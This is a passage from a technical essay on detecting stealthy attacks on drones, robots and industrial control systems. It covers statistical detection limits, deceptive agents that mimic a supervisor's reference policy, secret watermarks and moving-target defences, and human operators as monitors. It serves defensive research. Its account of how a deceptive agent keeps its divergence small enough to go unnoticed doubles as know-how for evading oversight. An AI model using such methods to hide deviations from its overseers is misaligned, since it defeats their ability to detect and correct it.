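An ambusher, by contrast, benefits when the drone is predictable. The ambusher will always guess correctly if the drone only takes route A, but has a one in four chance if it chooses evenly among four routes. The table compares several ways of choosing a route and shows how many consecutive trips down route B make hijacking at least 1,000 times likelier than chance as an explanation.

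| How the drone chooses its route | Ambusher's best guess is right | Trips down B needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 100% | 1 |
| A on 97% of trips, the others on 1% each | 97% | 2 |
| A on 70% of trips, the others on 10% each | 70% | 3 |
| All four equally often | 25% | 5 |
| A, C and D equally often, never B | 33% | 1 |

In the first four rows, every gain in safety from ambush makes a hijacking harder to detect. The last row avoids most of this conflict. A normal drone rarely or never takes route B, so taking it exposes the hijacker, and the operator can still vary the other routes as unpredictably as they like. But the operator has to know in advance which route a hijacker would want.

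A single trip is conclusive evidence of a hijacking only if nothing innocent could have caused it. For example, a drone might normally take route A but be sent down route B by storms on one trip in 100. Each trip down B is then at most 100 times as likely under a hijacking as under normal operation, and the operator needs to see two such trips to detect the hijacking.

The conflict also arises when a drone weaves at random along a fixed route. Suppose a gunner can hit it only by predicting its sideways position to within 2 metres. If the gunner's prediction error has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the prediction is close enough 68 per cent of the time. If the drone weaves enough to double the error, that falls to 38 per cent. But if the operator can't predict the weaving either, detecting a small bias will take up to four times as long.

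In all these examples, the operator knows no more about the drone's choices than the enemy does. An operator with a secret copy of the day's route could spot the first wrong turn.

### Departures from a reference policy

Real missions involve long sequences of choices, and wind or traffic can change the outcome of any of them. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies this case mathematically. A supervisor gives an agent a reference policy, which sets the probability of each action in each situation. The agent secretly pursues another goal while trying to appear to follow the policy. The supervisor sees where the agent goes but not which actions it chose.

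The agent looks for the policy whose paths diverge least from those the supervisor expects, while still reaching its own goal with a required probability. In the main example, the agent moves on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each move goes in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time and in another direction otherwise. The supervisor wants the agent to visit a yellow square and then a green one by the fastest route. The agent's own goal is to have a 30 per cent chance of reaching a red square, which an obedient agent would reach by accident about three times in 100,000.

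Under the best deceptive policy, the agent follows the rule all the way to the yellow square, because leaving earlier would make the divergence too large. It then heads for the red square, a detour that the randomness of its surroundings could explain. It first tries to move right, into an area where the reference policy leads downwards, so that it can follow the rule for part of the way.

Its divergence is still 2.975 nats per mission, because the reference policy follows almost a single path. Karabag and colleagues then tried a looser reference policy, under which an obedient agent reaches the red square about seven times in 1,000. The divergence fell to 0.899 nats. With one false alarm per 100,000 missions, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about four missions under the strict policy and about 13 under the looser one.

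Most of this difference comes from how often an obedient agent ends up on the red square. A supervisor who learned only whether the agent had reached it would still get at least 2.5 nats per mission under the strict policy and 0.88 under the looser one. As with route B, detection depends mainly on how rare the forbidden outcome is in normal operation.

An agent that needs to reach its goal only occasionally is much harder to detect. In a smaller example, the reference policy leads to the agent's goal by accident in one run in ten. An agent that reached it in every run would produce a divergence of 2.30 nats per run. An agent that needed to reach it in only one run in five could follow the reference policy in 89 per cent of runs, with a divergence of 0.04 nats per run. By Lorden's formula, the supervisor would need about five runs to detect the first agent and about 260 to detect the second.

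Supervisors can choose the reference policy with such agents in mind. In the smaller example, another action never leads to the agent's goal, so a supervisor who requires that action can detect any deviation. But Karabag and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows the agent's goal. They also show that a computer can find the agent's best deception efficiently, while the search for the best reference policy may stop at one that is better only than similar policies.

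Some environments are too random for any reference policy to make deception much easier to detect. On a 4 by 4 grid where moves went astray just as often, the best reference policy that was found kept away from the forbidden squares but still allowed a deception with a divergence of only 0.150 nats, which would take about 77 missions to detect.

The same mathematics applies to agents that are not malicious. Another of their examples is a patrol car in San Francisco that is meant to pass for ordinary traffic. The reference policy was based on traffic data, and under it a car passes the junction with the most crime on 28 per cent of trips. The patrol car had to reach that junction on at least 90 per cent of trips. Someone watching for patrols would get at least 0.85 nats of evidence per trip, so the car could not repeat this for long without standing out.

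### How much damage a stealthy attacker can do

Urbina and colleagues measured the damage an attacker can do without triggering a particular test. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, ask how much damage an attacker can do against a defender who may use any test. Their attacker replaces the controller's commands and knows both the plant's equations and the commands the controller intended to send.

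An attack is called strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than guessing, which happens exactly when the divergence is zero. If the attacker accepts some risk of detection, the measure of stealth is ε, the average divergence per time step over a long period. A larger ε lets the defender reduce false alarms faster as readings accumulate, while still catching most attacks.

The damage is the increase in the controller's error when it predicts the next reading. For a plant with one sensor, the attacker can multiply the variance of the residuals by at most δ, where

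δ = 2ε + 1 + ln δ

If ε is zero, δ is one and the attacker can do no damage. If ε is 0.125 nats, as it is for the 1-metre bias in 2 metres of noise, δ is about 1.88, so the standard deviation of the residuals can rise from 2 metres to about 2.7.

In systems where the attacker can reach this limit, they do so by adding carefully shaped random noise to the commands instead of a steady bias. The residuals then get larger but stay independent of one another. The noise adds about 3.5 square metres to the mean squared error, whereas an equally detectable steady bias adds only 1. The bias would still be more useful for steering a drone to a chosen place, because random errors largely cancel out over time.

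The limit is relative to the normal noise. If the drone's residuals had a standard deviation of 4 metres, an attacker with the same ε could add about 14 square metres. When a system is less predictable, an attacker can therefore go undetected for longer at a given level of damage, or do more damage at a given level of stealth.

Bai and colleagues assume a linear plant with normally distributed noise. They also exclude plants in which an attack on the commands can leave the readings unchanged, so their result does not contradict the earlier finding by Pasqualetti and colleagues that some attacks are undetectable.

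*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) points out that even when ε is low, the total evidence of an attack can keep growing, because ε limits only the evidence from each time step. At 0.001 nats per check, a drone that checks once a second would collect only 1.2 nats in a 20-minute flight, but 86 nats in a day. The paper therefore proposes a stricter definition, under which an attack is stealthy only if no detector does much better than random guessing, however long it runs.

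### Seeing the deviation

Detection requires some predictability, because an observer who does not know how a normal system behaves has no *p*₀ to compare with. That predictability can be purely statistical. The operator of the drone that chooses evenly among four routes cannot predict which one it will take on a given trip, but knows that each should come up about a quarter of the time.

Even when a system's behaviour is predictable, an operator can detect a deviation only if it changes what the operator observes. Suppose a drone always takes route A, which leaves the base by the north gate, and the operator has cameras only at the gates. If a hijacker diverts the drone to route B, which also leaves by the north gate, the operator still sees it leave as expected and gets no evidence of the diversion, however long it lasts.

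The drone that chooses evenly is easier to protect in this case. If a hijacker always sends it down B, the drone leaves by the north gate every time instead of half the time, so each trip doubles the odds that it has been hijacked rather than choosing by chance. Ten trips multiply those odds by 1,024. An operator who sees the whole route needs only five trips to reach the same figure.

Summarising the observations or seeing only part of them can never increase the divergence (a general theorem called the data processing inequality). An operator who receives only daily reports therefore never has more evidence than one who sees all the observations behind them, and may have much less.

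Even a complete record of the routes may not reveal a hijacking. A hijacker could let the drone that chooses evenly take each route on a quarter of its trips, but send it down route B whenever smugglers needed route A clear. If the order of the routes also looked random, the record would have the same distribution as a normal one, and the divergence would be zero. Bai and colleagues' result that a strictly stealthy attacker does no damage does not rule out this kind of harm, because they measure damage by the errors in the controller's own predictions. The operator would have to compare the routes with something outside the record, such as the dates on which smugglers got through.

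## Secret test signals and planned cross-checks

A drone that picks at random among four routes is hard to ambush, but its operator can't predict the route either. The operator can solve this by sharing a secret key, a long random number, with the drone. Both run the same program, which uses the key and the trip number to choose a route. The routes look random to anyone without the key, so an ambusher still has only one chance in four of guessing correctly, while the operator knows before each take-off where the drone should go.

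A hijacker who always sends the drone down route B now matches the schedule by chance on a quarter of trips. The operator has a three in four chance of noticing on the first trip, and the hijacker has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through five trips unnoticed. The key also exposes a hijacker who uses all four routes equally often while keeping route A clear for smugglers, because the drone deviates from the schedule the first time the hijacker changes a route. Storms can also cause deviations, so the operator should check the weather before suspecting a hijacker.

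Anyone who steals the key can predict the routes. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the key on the ground and loading only the next route before each flight, so that a captured drone reveals nothing about later trips. That doesn't stop an insider who can read the schedule. The operator also needs to track the drone without relying on its own reports, because a hijacker who controls its software can read the planned route and falsely report having flown it.

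Some detectors work without a secret. The robot monitor in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* had average rates of false alarms and missed attacks below 1 per cent in 20 experiments, with an average delay of no more than 0.40 seconds. But it needed at least one of the robot's three sensors to give true readings, so a secret is most useful against an attacker who can falsify all three.

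### Random noise in the commands

A physical watermark is a small secret random signal that a controller adds to its commands. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed it in 2009 to detect replay attacks like Stuxnet's, in which recorded readings replace the live ones. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of such methods by Liu, Mo and Johansson, explains that in some plants a detector can catch a replay without a watermark, because small differences between the recording and the detector's prediction grow at every step. In other plants these differences die away, and without a watermark the detector then raises alarms no more often during a replay than in normal operation.

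The basic method has four steps:

1. The controller works out its normal command *u*\* and adds a random number Δ*u*, with a mean of zero and a variance of *Q*.
2. The plant responds to the whole command, so genuine readings contain an echo of Δ*u*.
3. The detector knows Δ*u* and includes its effect in the prediction.
4. During a replay, the prediction follows the new noise while the recording contains an echo of old noise, so the residuals grow.

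The usual statistic is chi-squared, which adds up the last *T* squared residuals after dividing each by its normal variance *P*:

*g* = Σ *r*² / *P*

For one sensor, *g* averages *T* in normal operation and *T*(1 + 2*U*/*P*) during a replay, where *U* is the variance that the watermark adds to the prediction. The factor of 2 appears because the watermark affects both the prediction and the recording, and the two effects are unrelated. Suppose a hovering drone has residuals with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the watermark typically moves its predicted position by 1 metre. Then *P* is 4 and *U* is 1, so over 20 checks the average of *g* rises from 20 to 30 during a replay.

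The chi-squared test uses only the size of the residuals and ignores their expected direction. If the watermark should have pushed the drone 1 metre east, but the reading is a recording, the residual will tend to lie 1 metre to the west. According to Liu and colleagues, the best test compares each residual with this expected error as well as with zero. If each push affects only one check and the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 checks, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 83 checks for this test. The best test that ignores direction would need about 244.

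Looking for the watermark itself can also help separate attacks from faults. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) combines added noise with randomly dropped commands, and compares the chi-squared test with one that measures how well the readings correlate with the watermark. The correlation test detected attacks better in every simulated case. In another 500 simulated trials with a sensor fault, the chi-squared test raised an alarm on average and the correlation test did not, because the faulty readings still contained the watermark. An operator would want to run both tests, since a broken sensor also needs attention.

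### The price of a watermark

The added noise worsens the plant's performance, which engineers measure with a control cost that combines the squared errors in the plant's state with the squared size of the commands. The noise raises this cost in proportion to *Q*. In the drone example, halving the typical movement to 0.5 metres would cut the increase to a quarter, but the best test would then need about 358 checks instead of 83.

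*Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) simulated a watermark strong enough to raise the control cost by 40 per cent. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, the evidence of a replay faded to zero without the watermark but stayed above a fixed minimum with it. A 40 per cent increase is a lot to accept all the time for protection against a rare attack. A weaker watermark raises the control cost less but lowers the minimum in proportion.

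Designers can reduce the loss of performance in several ways. They can choose the combination of commands that produces the most detectable response for a given loss, or add the noise only at intervals. *Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024) replaces the independent noise with a randomly delayed copy of the system's estimated state, and applies this to a temperature controller. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) adds no noise to the commands and instead checks the frequencies of the signals for signs of a replay, but its method requires a controller that is itself stable.

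Ferrari and Teixeira (2020), in *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*, put the watermark on the sensor readings instead. Filters distort each sensor's output before transmission, and matching filters at the other end restore it. Without an attack, the controller gets the original readings and loses no performance. After the filters switch settings, a recording made earlier no longer matches them. But if someone holds a heater against a temperature sensor, the false temperature passes through the filters like a true one.

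A watermark in the commands fails if the attacker can read the commands and knows how the plant responds, because the attacker can then calculate the correct echo and add it to false readings. Liu and colleagues report that Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro re-examined Mo and Sinopoli's scheme and found that it misses attackers who both intercept the plant's data and learn its behaviour. They proposed using several watermarks to make such attacks harder. An insider who can copy the watermark's random numbers does not need to intercept the commands.

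### Parameters that change on a secret schedule

A covert attack cancels only its own effects on the readings and leaves the plant's response to the watermark intact, so even a perfectly secret watermark won't reveal it. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2017) presents a defence for this case, assuming an attacker who can read and alter every command and reading and knows the plant's equations.

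The defender attaches extra components that respond to the plant, and keeps changing how they respond. These could be circuits with variable resistors, or sensors that measure the plant's waste heat under changing conditions. If *x* is the plant's state and *x*ₑ is the state of the extra components, then, leaving out noise,

*x*ₑ(*k*+1) = *A*₁(*k*) *x*ₑ(*k*) + *A*₂(*k*) *x*(*k*) + *B*ₑ(*k*) *u*(*k*)

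*y*ₑ(*k*) = *C*ₑ(*k*) *x*ₑ(*k*)

A random number generator chooses new values for *A*₁, *A*₂, *B*ₑ and *C*ₑ at every step. The operator runs an identical generator from the same secret starting number, or seed, so nobody has to send the values over the network. The attacker can exactly cancel the effect of the harmful commands on the ordinary readings, but has to estimate their effect on *y*ₑ. The error in this estimate goes into the residuals, where a chi-squared test checks for it.

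Suppose an attack heats a tank by 5 degrees, and an extra sensor multiplies any change in temperature by a secret factor between 1 and 3. An attacker who assumes a factor of 2 will subtract 10 from the reading to hide the heating, when the right amount could be anything from 5 to 15. If there is only one secret factor, the attacker could work it out by comparing the extra sensor's reading with the ordinary one. The defender therefore has to change several quantities together, and faster than the attacker can identify them.

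Control performance does not get worse, because the controller ignores the extra readings, so its commands also carry no information about the secret values. The expense comes from the extra components and sensors, which would be easier to fit in a chemical plant than on a small drone. The evidence so far is mainly mathematical. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) extends the method to identify which sensors are malicious and claims that the extended method can detect even the stealthiest attacks, but leaves its application to specific systems for future work.

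Weerakkody and Sinopoli also had insiders in mind, such as the disgruntled employee who attacked a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia. An insider might know every equation of the plant and still be unable to hide an attack without the seed, but the method doesn't protect against one who has access to it.

### Switching a sensor off

Radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and ultrasonic rangefinders send out energy and measure what comes back. If such a sensor stops transmitting, the returning signal should stop too. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) uses this fact in a method called PyCRA, and applies it to the magnetic wheel-speed sensors that anti-lock brakes depend on. In a simulation, a car braking on ice skidded off the road after a false signal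 made one rear wheel seem slower than it was.

PyCRA switches the sensor's transmitter off for a few milliseconds at random moments. A spoofer who knows about the method will try to stop at the same time, but can't predict when the silence will come, and no physical transmitter stops instantly. The sensor can therefore detect the attack from the signal it still receives after its own transmitter is off.

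The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example it took 35 milliseconds, compared with 2 for the spoofer's signal, which would otherwise have been hidden. PyCRA therefore uses a model to predict how the genuine signal should fade, and averages the squared residuals over the last *T* readings of the silence:

*g* = (1/*T*) Σ *r*²

PyCRA raises an alarm if *g* exceeds a threshold. The researchers tested this on a toothed ring from a Mazda RX-7, using a second magnetic coil as the spoofer. In more than 30 experiments, with 10,000 readings a second, PyCRA could accurately detect a spoofer whose signal took 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds to stop. With 30,000 readings a second, it could accurately detect one whose signal took 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds to stop. Commercial coils powerful enough for the attack take much longer than 0.2 milliseconds to stop.

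PyCRA can also identify and ignore the spoofer's frequencies, so that the sensor keeps reporting the correct speed. In more than 90 further experiments, this usually required the spoofer's signal to last 10 to 15 milliseconds into the silence. A spoofer that stopped sooner could therefore set off the alarm and still corrupt the speed reading.

The sensor can slow the spoofer's reactions by resuming its signal at reduced strength after each silence. The spoofer then has to distinguish a faint signal from noise before restarting the attack, and reacting sooner means more mistakes. If the sensor cuts the signal's amplitude to a third, the spoofer needs nine times as long to detect it with the same risk of error. If the spoofer has even a 1 per cent chance of restarting too early at each silence, its chance of exposure over 100 silences is at least 63 per cent.

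Only the sensor needs the timing of the silences, so there is no shared key to steal. Each silence interrupts normal readings for a few milliseconds. But the method assumes that the attacker can't reach the sensor's hardware or software, so it doesn't protect against an insider who maintains them. It also becomes less reliable if temperature or age changes the sensor and nobody updates the model. A decoy that merely reflects the sensor's own signal would fall silent at the right moment and pass the test. Cameras and satellite receivers can't use the method because they don't transmit, which is why satellite navigation needs authentication built into the signal.

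*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that randomly varying the shape of a lidar's pulses requires extra components and may make the lidar less sensitive. It proposes comparing scans from neighbouring cars instead. The lidar spoofers demonstrated so far can target only one sensor at a time, so a phantom obstacle in one car's scan will be missing from its neighbour's. The method identified several types of attack in simulation, but it assumes that at most one attack is under way.

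### Robots that watch one another

In an automated warehouse, a central computer gives each robot a route, and the robots report their positions as they move. A compromised robot can enter a forbidden area, perhaps one where a person is working, while reporting that it is on its route. In 2019 Wardega, Tron and Li proposed planning the routes so that robots observe one another at set times. If a robot is not where another robot should observe it, the second robot's report shows that the first robot's reported position is false.

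*HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) describes a check in which each robot reports whether its own move succeeded and which other robots it saw, and where. The central computer compares these reports with the ones expected from the plan. It treats any mismatch as a detection, including a missing robot or one in the wrong place, and uses no statistical threshold. The rule is simple, but a robot that stops for an obstacle will also cause a mismatch.

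The 2019 method could guarantee detecting only one compromised robot. Suitable routes did not always exist, and searching for them took too long for large fleets. The 2023 method uses ordinary routes and keeps their later steps secret. The central computer announces as many steps as it can without giving a compromised robot enough information to be sure of reaching a forbidden area unseen.

Suppose a compromised robot plans a five-step detour, and the computer has announced only the first three steps of another robot's route. If the other robot might then turn north and see the detour, the compromised robot can't be certain of escaping detection. If the computer had announced the whole route in advance, the compromised robot could check whether the other robot was going to turn.

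The researchers prove that an attacker who acts only when sure of staying hidden will never leave the planned route. This holds even with several compromised robots, if they can't coordinate. The proof does not guarantee that the system will catch an attacker who takes the risk, since the colleague may not turn north after all. The computer took at most two minutes on one processor core to check the announcements for 100 robots. Short announcements reduce performance because they leave the robots less able to cope with network delays. In the worst case, the robots learn only one step at a time.

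*Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning* (2024) combines planned sightings with reachability analysis, which calculates where a robot could go between sightings. For example, if a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second is seen twice at the same spot, 60 seconds apart, it can't have visited an area 40 metres away, even if nobody watched it in between.

Compromised robots that could communicate secretly might share what they knew or cover for one another in their reports. Someone with access to the central computer could read the whole plan and find a time when no robot was due to look.

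## The human operator as detector

People who have worked with a machine for some time often notice that it is behaving oddly before they can say what is wrong. They are comparing its behaviour with a mental model, their idea of how the machine behaves and what it will do next. Their prediction is vaguer than an automated detector's but draws on far more knowledge.

Training teaches operators a system's rules, for example that a drone climbs before it turns for home. From experience, they learn how much its behaviour normally varies, such as how late it tends to arrive in a headwind. The display shows them what it is doing now, but also limits what they can notice. An operator who sees only a dot on a map can't tell that the drone is tilting more than usual.

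Operators also know things that nobody has entered into the software. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a University of Virginia report on drone pilots under cyberattack, gives as examples the current state of a battle and the effect that reconfiguring one system would have on other activities. An operator who knows the purpose of a flight can also notice that a drone is flying away from the village it should be photographing, even if its motion is smooth and fits the equations of motion perfectly.

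### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case of a person overruling an alarm occurred just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warning; neither sabotage nor spoofing was involved.

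The software could check only whether the signals looked like launches. Petrov also expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles at once, so an attack with five made little sense to him. He knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. A malfunction was much more likely than a real attack to produce a warning of five launches.

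The Petrov case is weaker evidence for human judgement than it may seem. Petrov is famous because he was right, but the same reasoning would have failed if the United States had opened with a small strike. An enemy who knew what Soviet officers expected could have made a real attack look too small to be genuine. Attackers can learn an operator's mental model and stay within it, just as they can with a software model.

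### From suspicion to a decision

Most odd behaviour has an innocent cause, so an operator who notices it still has to decide whether to treat it as an attack. *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks* describes suspicion as the link between people's normal way of working and their ability to change it when an attack occurs. Gay's *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* applies to unmanned vehicles a theory in which malicious intent is a critical part of suspicion. An operator who never considers that someone may mean harm will treat the problem as a breakdown.

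In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), Gay, Horowitz and colleagues at the University of Virginia studied suspicion in 32 air force officers, who ran an unmanned ground vehicle through eight simulated missions. An automated monitor called the Sentinel warned them of suspected attacks, but it sometimes raised a false alert or missed an attack. The officers' suspicion rose when an attack and an alert came together, but not when an alert came alone. Of their responses to false alerts, 95.3 per cent were rated highly desirable.

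The officers did worse when an attack came without an alert. They became more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and their decisions varied widely. The researchers rated 17.2 per cent of the responses as less desirable and 21.9 per cent as over-reliance on the system. These percentages would fit two such missions per officer, which would make 21.9 per cent equal to 14 of 64 responses.

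Officers who were more suspicious also performed worse overall. Suspicion may not have been the cause, since an attack without an alert would both raise suspicion and make the decision harder. In his dissertation, Gay concludes that an alert does not create suspicion by itself, but can prompt a wider search for information that may do so. An alert therefore serves mainly to make the operator look further, and its value depends on what other information the operator can check.

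### Comparing the camera with the map

Researchers at Duke University gave operators of simulated drones an independent way to check each drone's position. A map showed the drone's reported position, while a live camera view showed the ground beneath its true position. If the two didn't match, someone was probably spoofing the drone's satellite navigation.

The 36 participants, aged 19 to 34, each flew two 18-minute missions. One mission had three drones and six alerts about possible spoofing, and the other had six drones and nine alerts. Participants also had to steer around hazard areas and count road junctions at each target. In a real attack, the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course, and an alert followed 10 to 20 seconds later. Seven of each participant's 15 alerts were false. Participants who decided an attack was real could take control of the drone and send it home.

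The participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false alerts, with only a tutorial and a practice session as training. In about two-thirds of the missions, they judged at least 80 per cent of the alerts correctly. Twelve participants lost at least one drone to an attack.

Participants who took longer over their checks were right less often. This may only be because difficult cases took longer, so it doesn't justify hurrying operators. Participants who played more video games did better. The two who played every day made no mistakes, but two people are too few to justify recruiting operators by how much they play.

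*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) sorts the experiment's 641 location checks by what the participants compared. They used road patterns in 59.3 per cent of checks, and these had the lowest error rate, 15.0 per cent. Error rates were 20.4 per cent for terrain, such as a coastline, and 19.3 per cent for distinctive landmarks. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) uses a statistical model of the participants' actions to identify two dominant ways of carrying out the checks. Neither was significantly more accurate, so there is no obvious best routine to teach.

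Signal detection theory helps to interpret the two success rates. As a review of vigilance research by MITRE, an American research organisation, explains, someone watching for a signal can score a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. Which of these occurs depends partly on how much evidence the person demands before deciding that a signal is there. The theory separates this threshold from the person's ability to tell the two situations apart, which it measures as

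*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, assuming the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both situations. The Duke participants had a hit rate of 0.78 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, so *d*′ is 0.77 + 0.99, or about 1.8. With the same ability but a stricter threshold, they could have cut their false alarm rate to 5 per cent, but would then have recognised only about 55 per cent of real attacks. Recognising 95 per cent of real attacks would have meant mistaking about 45 per cent of the false alerts for real ones.

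Human checks of this quality can still improve a detector whose alarms are mostly false. The detector in the earlier base-rate example gave 95 real alarms and 999 false ones. Operators as accurate as those at Duke would confirm about 74 of the real alarms and 160 of the false ones. This would raise the share of alarms that were real from 9 per cent to about 32 per cent, but the operators would dismiss about 21 real attacks. IDA, an American defence research institute, recommends combining imperfect threat detectors in tiers for the same reason. The calculation assumes that operators would keep the same threshold for confirming an alarm when ten out of eleven were false. At Duke about half were false, and the participants had no reason to become cynical.

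### Choosing when to ask for a check

A check takes the operator's time, and over some places it is almost useless. If the drone's true and reported positions are both above similar farmland, the camera view will seem to confirm the false position. Elfar and colleagues therefore developed software that plans the drone's route and the timing of the operator's checks together.

The software treats the mission as a game against a spoofer who wants to stay hidden. At each step the drone moves in one of eight compass directions, and the spoofer can divert it by at most one direction, for example from north to north-east. The drone's true position is uncertain, so the software has to allow for every place it could have reached since the last successful check, and the number of possible places grows with each step.

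To predict whether an operator would notice the difference between two places, the researchers asked people to rate how similar the images were in 100 pairs of aerial images. They then trained a model to predict these ratings from the roads, terrain and landmarks. The planner looks for a route that avoids known hazards and leads to a place where the operator is likely to judge the position correctly.

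On a map divided into 10 by 10 squares, the software could guarantee a higher chance of a correct check when the first check came earlier, but checking early left the drone further from its target. A check after six moves was a good compromise, with a smaller detour than nearby alternatives and almost the same chance of a correct answer as a check after seven or eight. Against the worst possible attack, the plan needed more than four checks to guarantee any chance of reaching the target, even assuming that the spoofer left the first part of the flight alone.

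The planner can limit the number of checks, but its predictions don't account for the operator's skill or current workload, and it assumes that repeating a check doesn't affect accuracy. Time pressure affected how people judged which of two places they were less likely to confuse with the target. Those with enough time tended to choose places from the safer route, but a group with a tight time limit showed no such preference. People in that group said they had mostly picked the upper image because they had no time to inspect the lower one.

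### Noticing without an alert

The Duke participants always had an alert showing which drone to check. Spotting an attack without one is harder, particularly after a long uneventful period. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. A drone drifting a few centimetres each second is a less distinct signal than a double jump.

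Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots without giving them any alarm. The pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172 on three short flights. On the way to Fort Myers, false distances and headings pointed towards another airport nearby. On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, a false heading led to the parallel runway and the displayed speed was too high. After take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed fell to 60 knots and then to zero.

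The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. Beginners took 52 seconds, pilots with a private licence or instrument rating 47, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating 42. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but it uses the critical value for a test of two groups with six measurements in total, so the ten-second gap is only suggestive. There is stronger evidence that experienced pilots handled the situations better, with a *p*-value of about 0.005. They also looked at more of the instruments and were more likely to radio for help when unsure.

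Pilots at every level of experience seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. On the second and third flights this was a sensible guess, because an aircraft measures its airspeed from air pressure, which false satellite signals don't affect. However, some pilots reacted dangerously and lost control of the situation, for example by diving steeply to regain speed they had never lost.

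On average, the pilots spent 70.7 per cent of their viewing time on the group of displays that included the false readings. On the Fort Myers flight, the moving map still showed the aircraft's true position because the simulator could not falsify it, so a pilot could have discovered the diversion by comparing the map with the main display. A real spoofer would normally falsify both, so the pilot would need radar, a landmark or a controller's help.

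### Several drones per operator

The Duke participants were not significantly worse at judging alerts with six drones than with three, but the average damage from hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4 on the researchers' scale. Participants seem to have kept up with the tasks that came with an alert and neglected the routes, which they had to check without being prompted. Those who spent more time counting junctions also judged the alerts less accurately.

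Without alerts, watching for spoofing would compete for the same attention. In the earlier example of a drone that had to stay within 500 metres of its route, the operator needed about five position checks in a 20-minute flight, even with a CUSUM detector running. Six drones would need 30 checks, or one every 40 seconds, which would leave little time for the mission.

### Too much trust and too many alarms

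Operators with too much to watch have to rely on the monitor, and may treat its silence as proof that nothing is wrong. Silence is good evidence that no careless attacker is present. If a detector catches 95 per cent of careless attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean flights, the absence of an alarm cuts the odds of such an attack by a factor of about 20. But it provides no evidence about an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold. The Virginia officers who relied too much on the system faced this kind of silence. Gay and colleagues point out that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems, not to suspect them.

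Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) includes a survey of 26 air traffic controllers about false warnings that two aircraft were too close together. The warnings had increased their workload, according to 73 per cent, and 38 per cent said that they had become less aware of the situation around them. The survey recorded the controllers' impressions and did not measure their performance. IDA warns that operators may turn off threat detectors that "cry wolf" and take the chance that no real threat will appear.

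The same fault can lead operators to trust a system too little or too much. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an imaginary AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If controllers can't understand its recommendations in the time available, they may start ignoring them or accept them all. The example comes from a design analysis, not an experiment, but it suggests why simply telling operators to trust a system more, or less, is unlikely to help.

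### Displays that repeat the false data

Even an alert operator can't detect an attack from a display if everything on it comes from the compromised data, as with the yacht's chart and Stuxnet's replayed readings. At Duke, people could detect spoofing because the attack did not affect the camera. If an attacker replaced the live video with a recording from the expected route, the video would match that route and falsely reassure them. An operator could test for this by turning the camera or ordering a small change of course, since the view in a recording would not change to match.

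A display can also hide a disagreement between sensors that the machine has already measured. Navigation software usually combines sensor readings into one best estimate, so the operator sees a single dot even if the sensors conflict, as the altimeter and satellite receiver did on the Texas drone. Showing both readings and the difference between them would give the operator a reason for suspicion. It would also add clutter, and none of the experiments here compared such a display with one that shows only the combined position.

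### Training and clear instructions

The clearest evidence that preparation helps comes from truck drivers. In *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025), 50 people drove a medium-heavy truck on a real road. During the drive, the speedometer and engine-speed gauge dropped to zero, every warning light came on, including a red "Stop" light, and an alarm beeped continuously. This lasted for 60 seconds or until the driver stopped. Some drivers had no warning, some knew that a cyberattack was possible, and others had also been given a simple procedure for responding to one.

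| Information before the drive | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professional drivers who stopped | Average reaction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 30.3 seconds |
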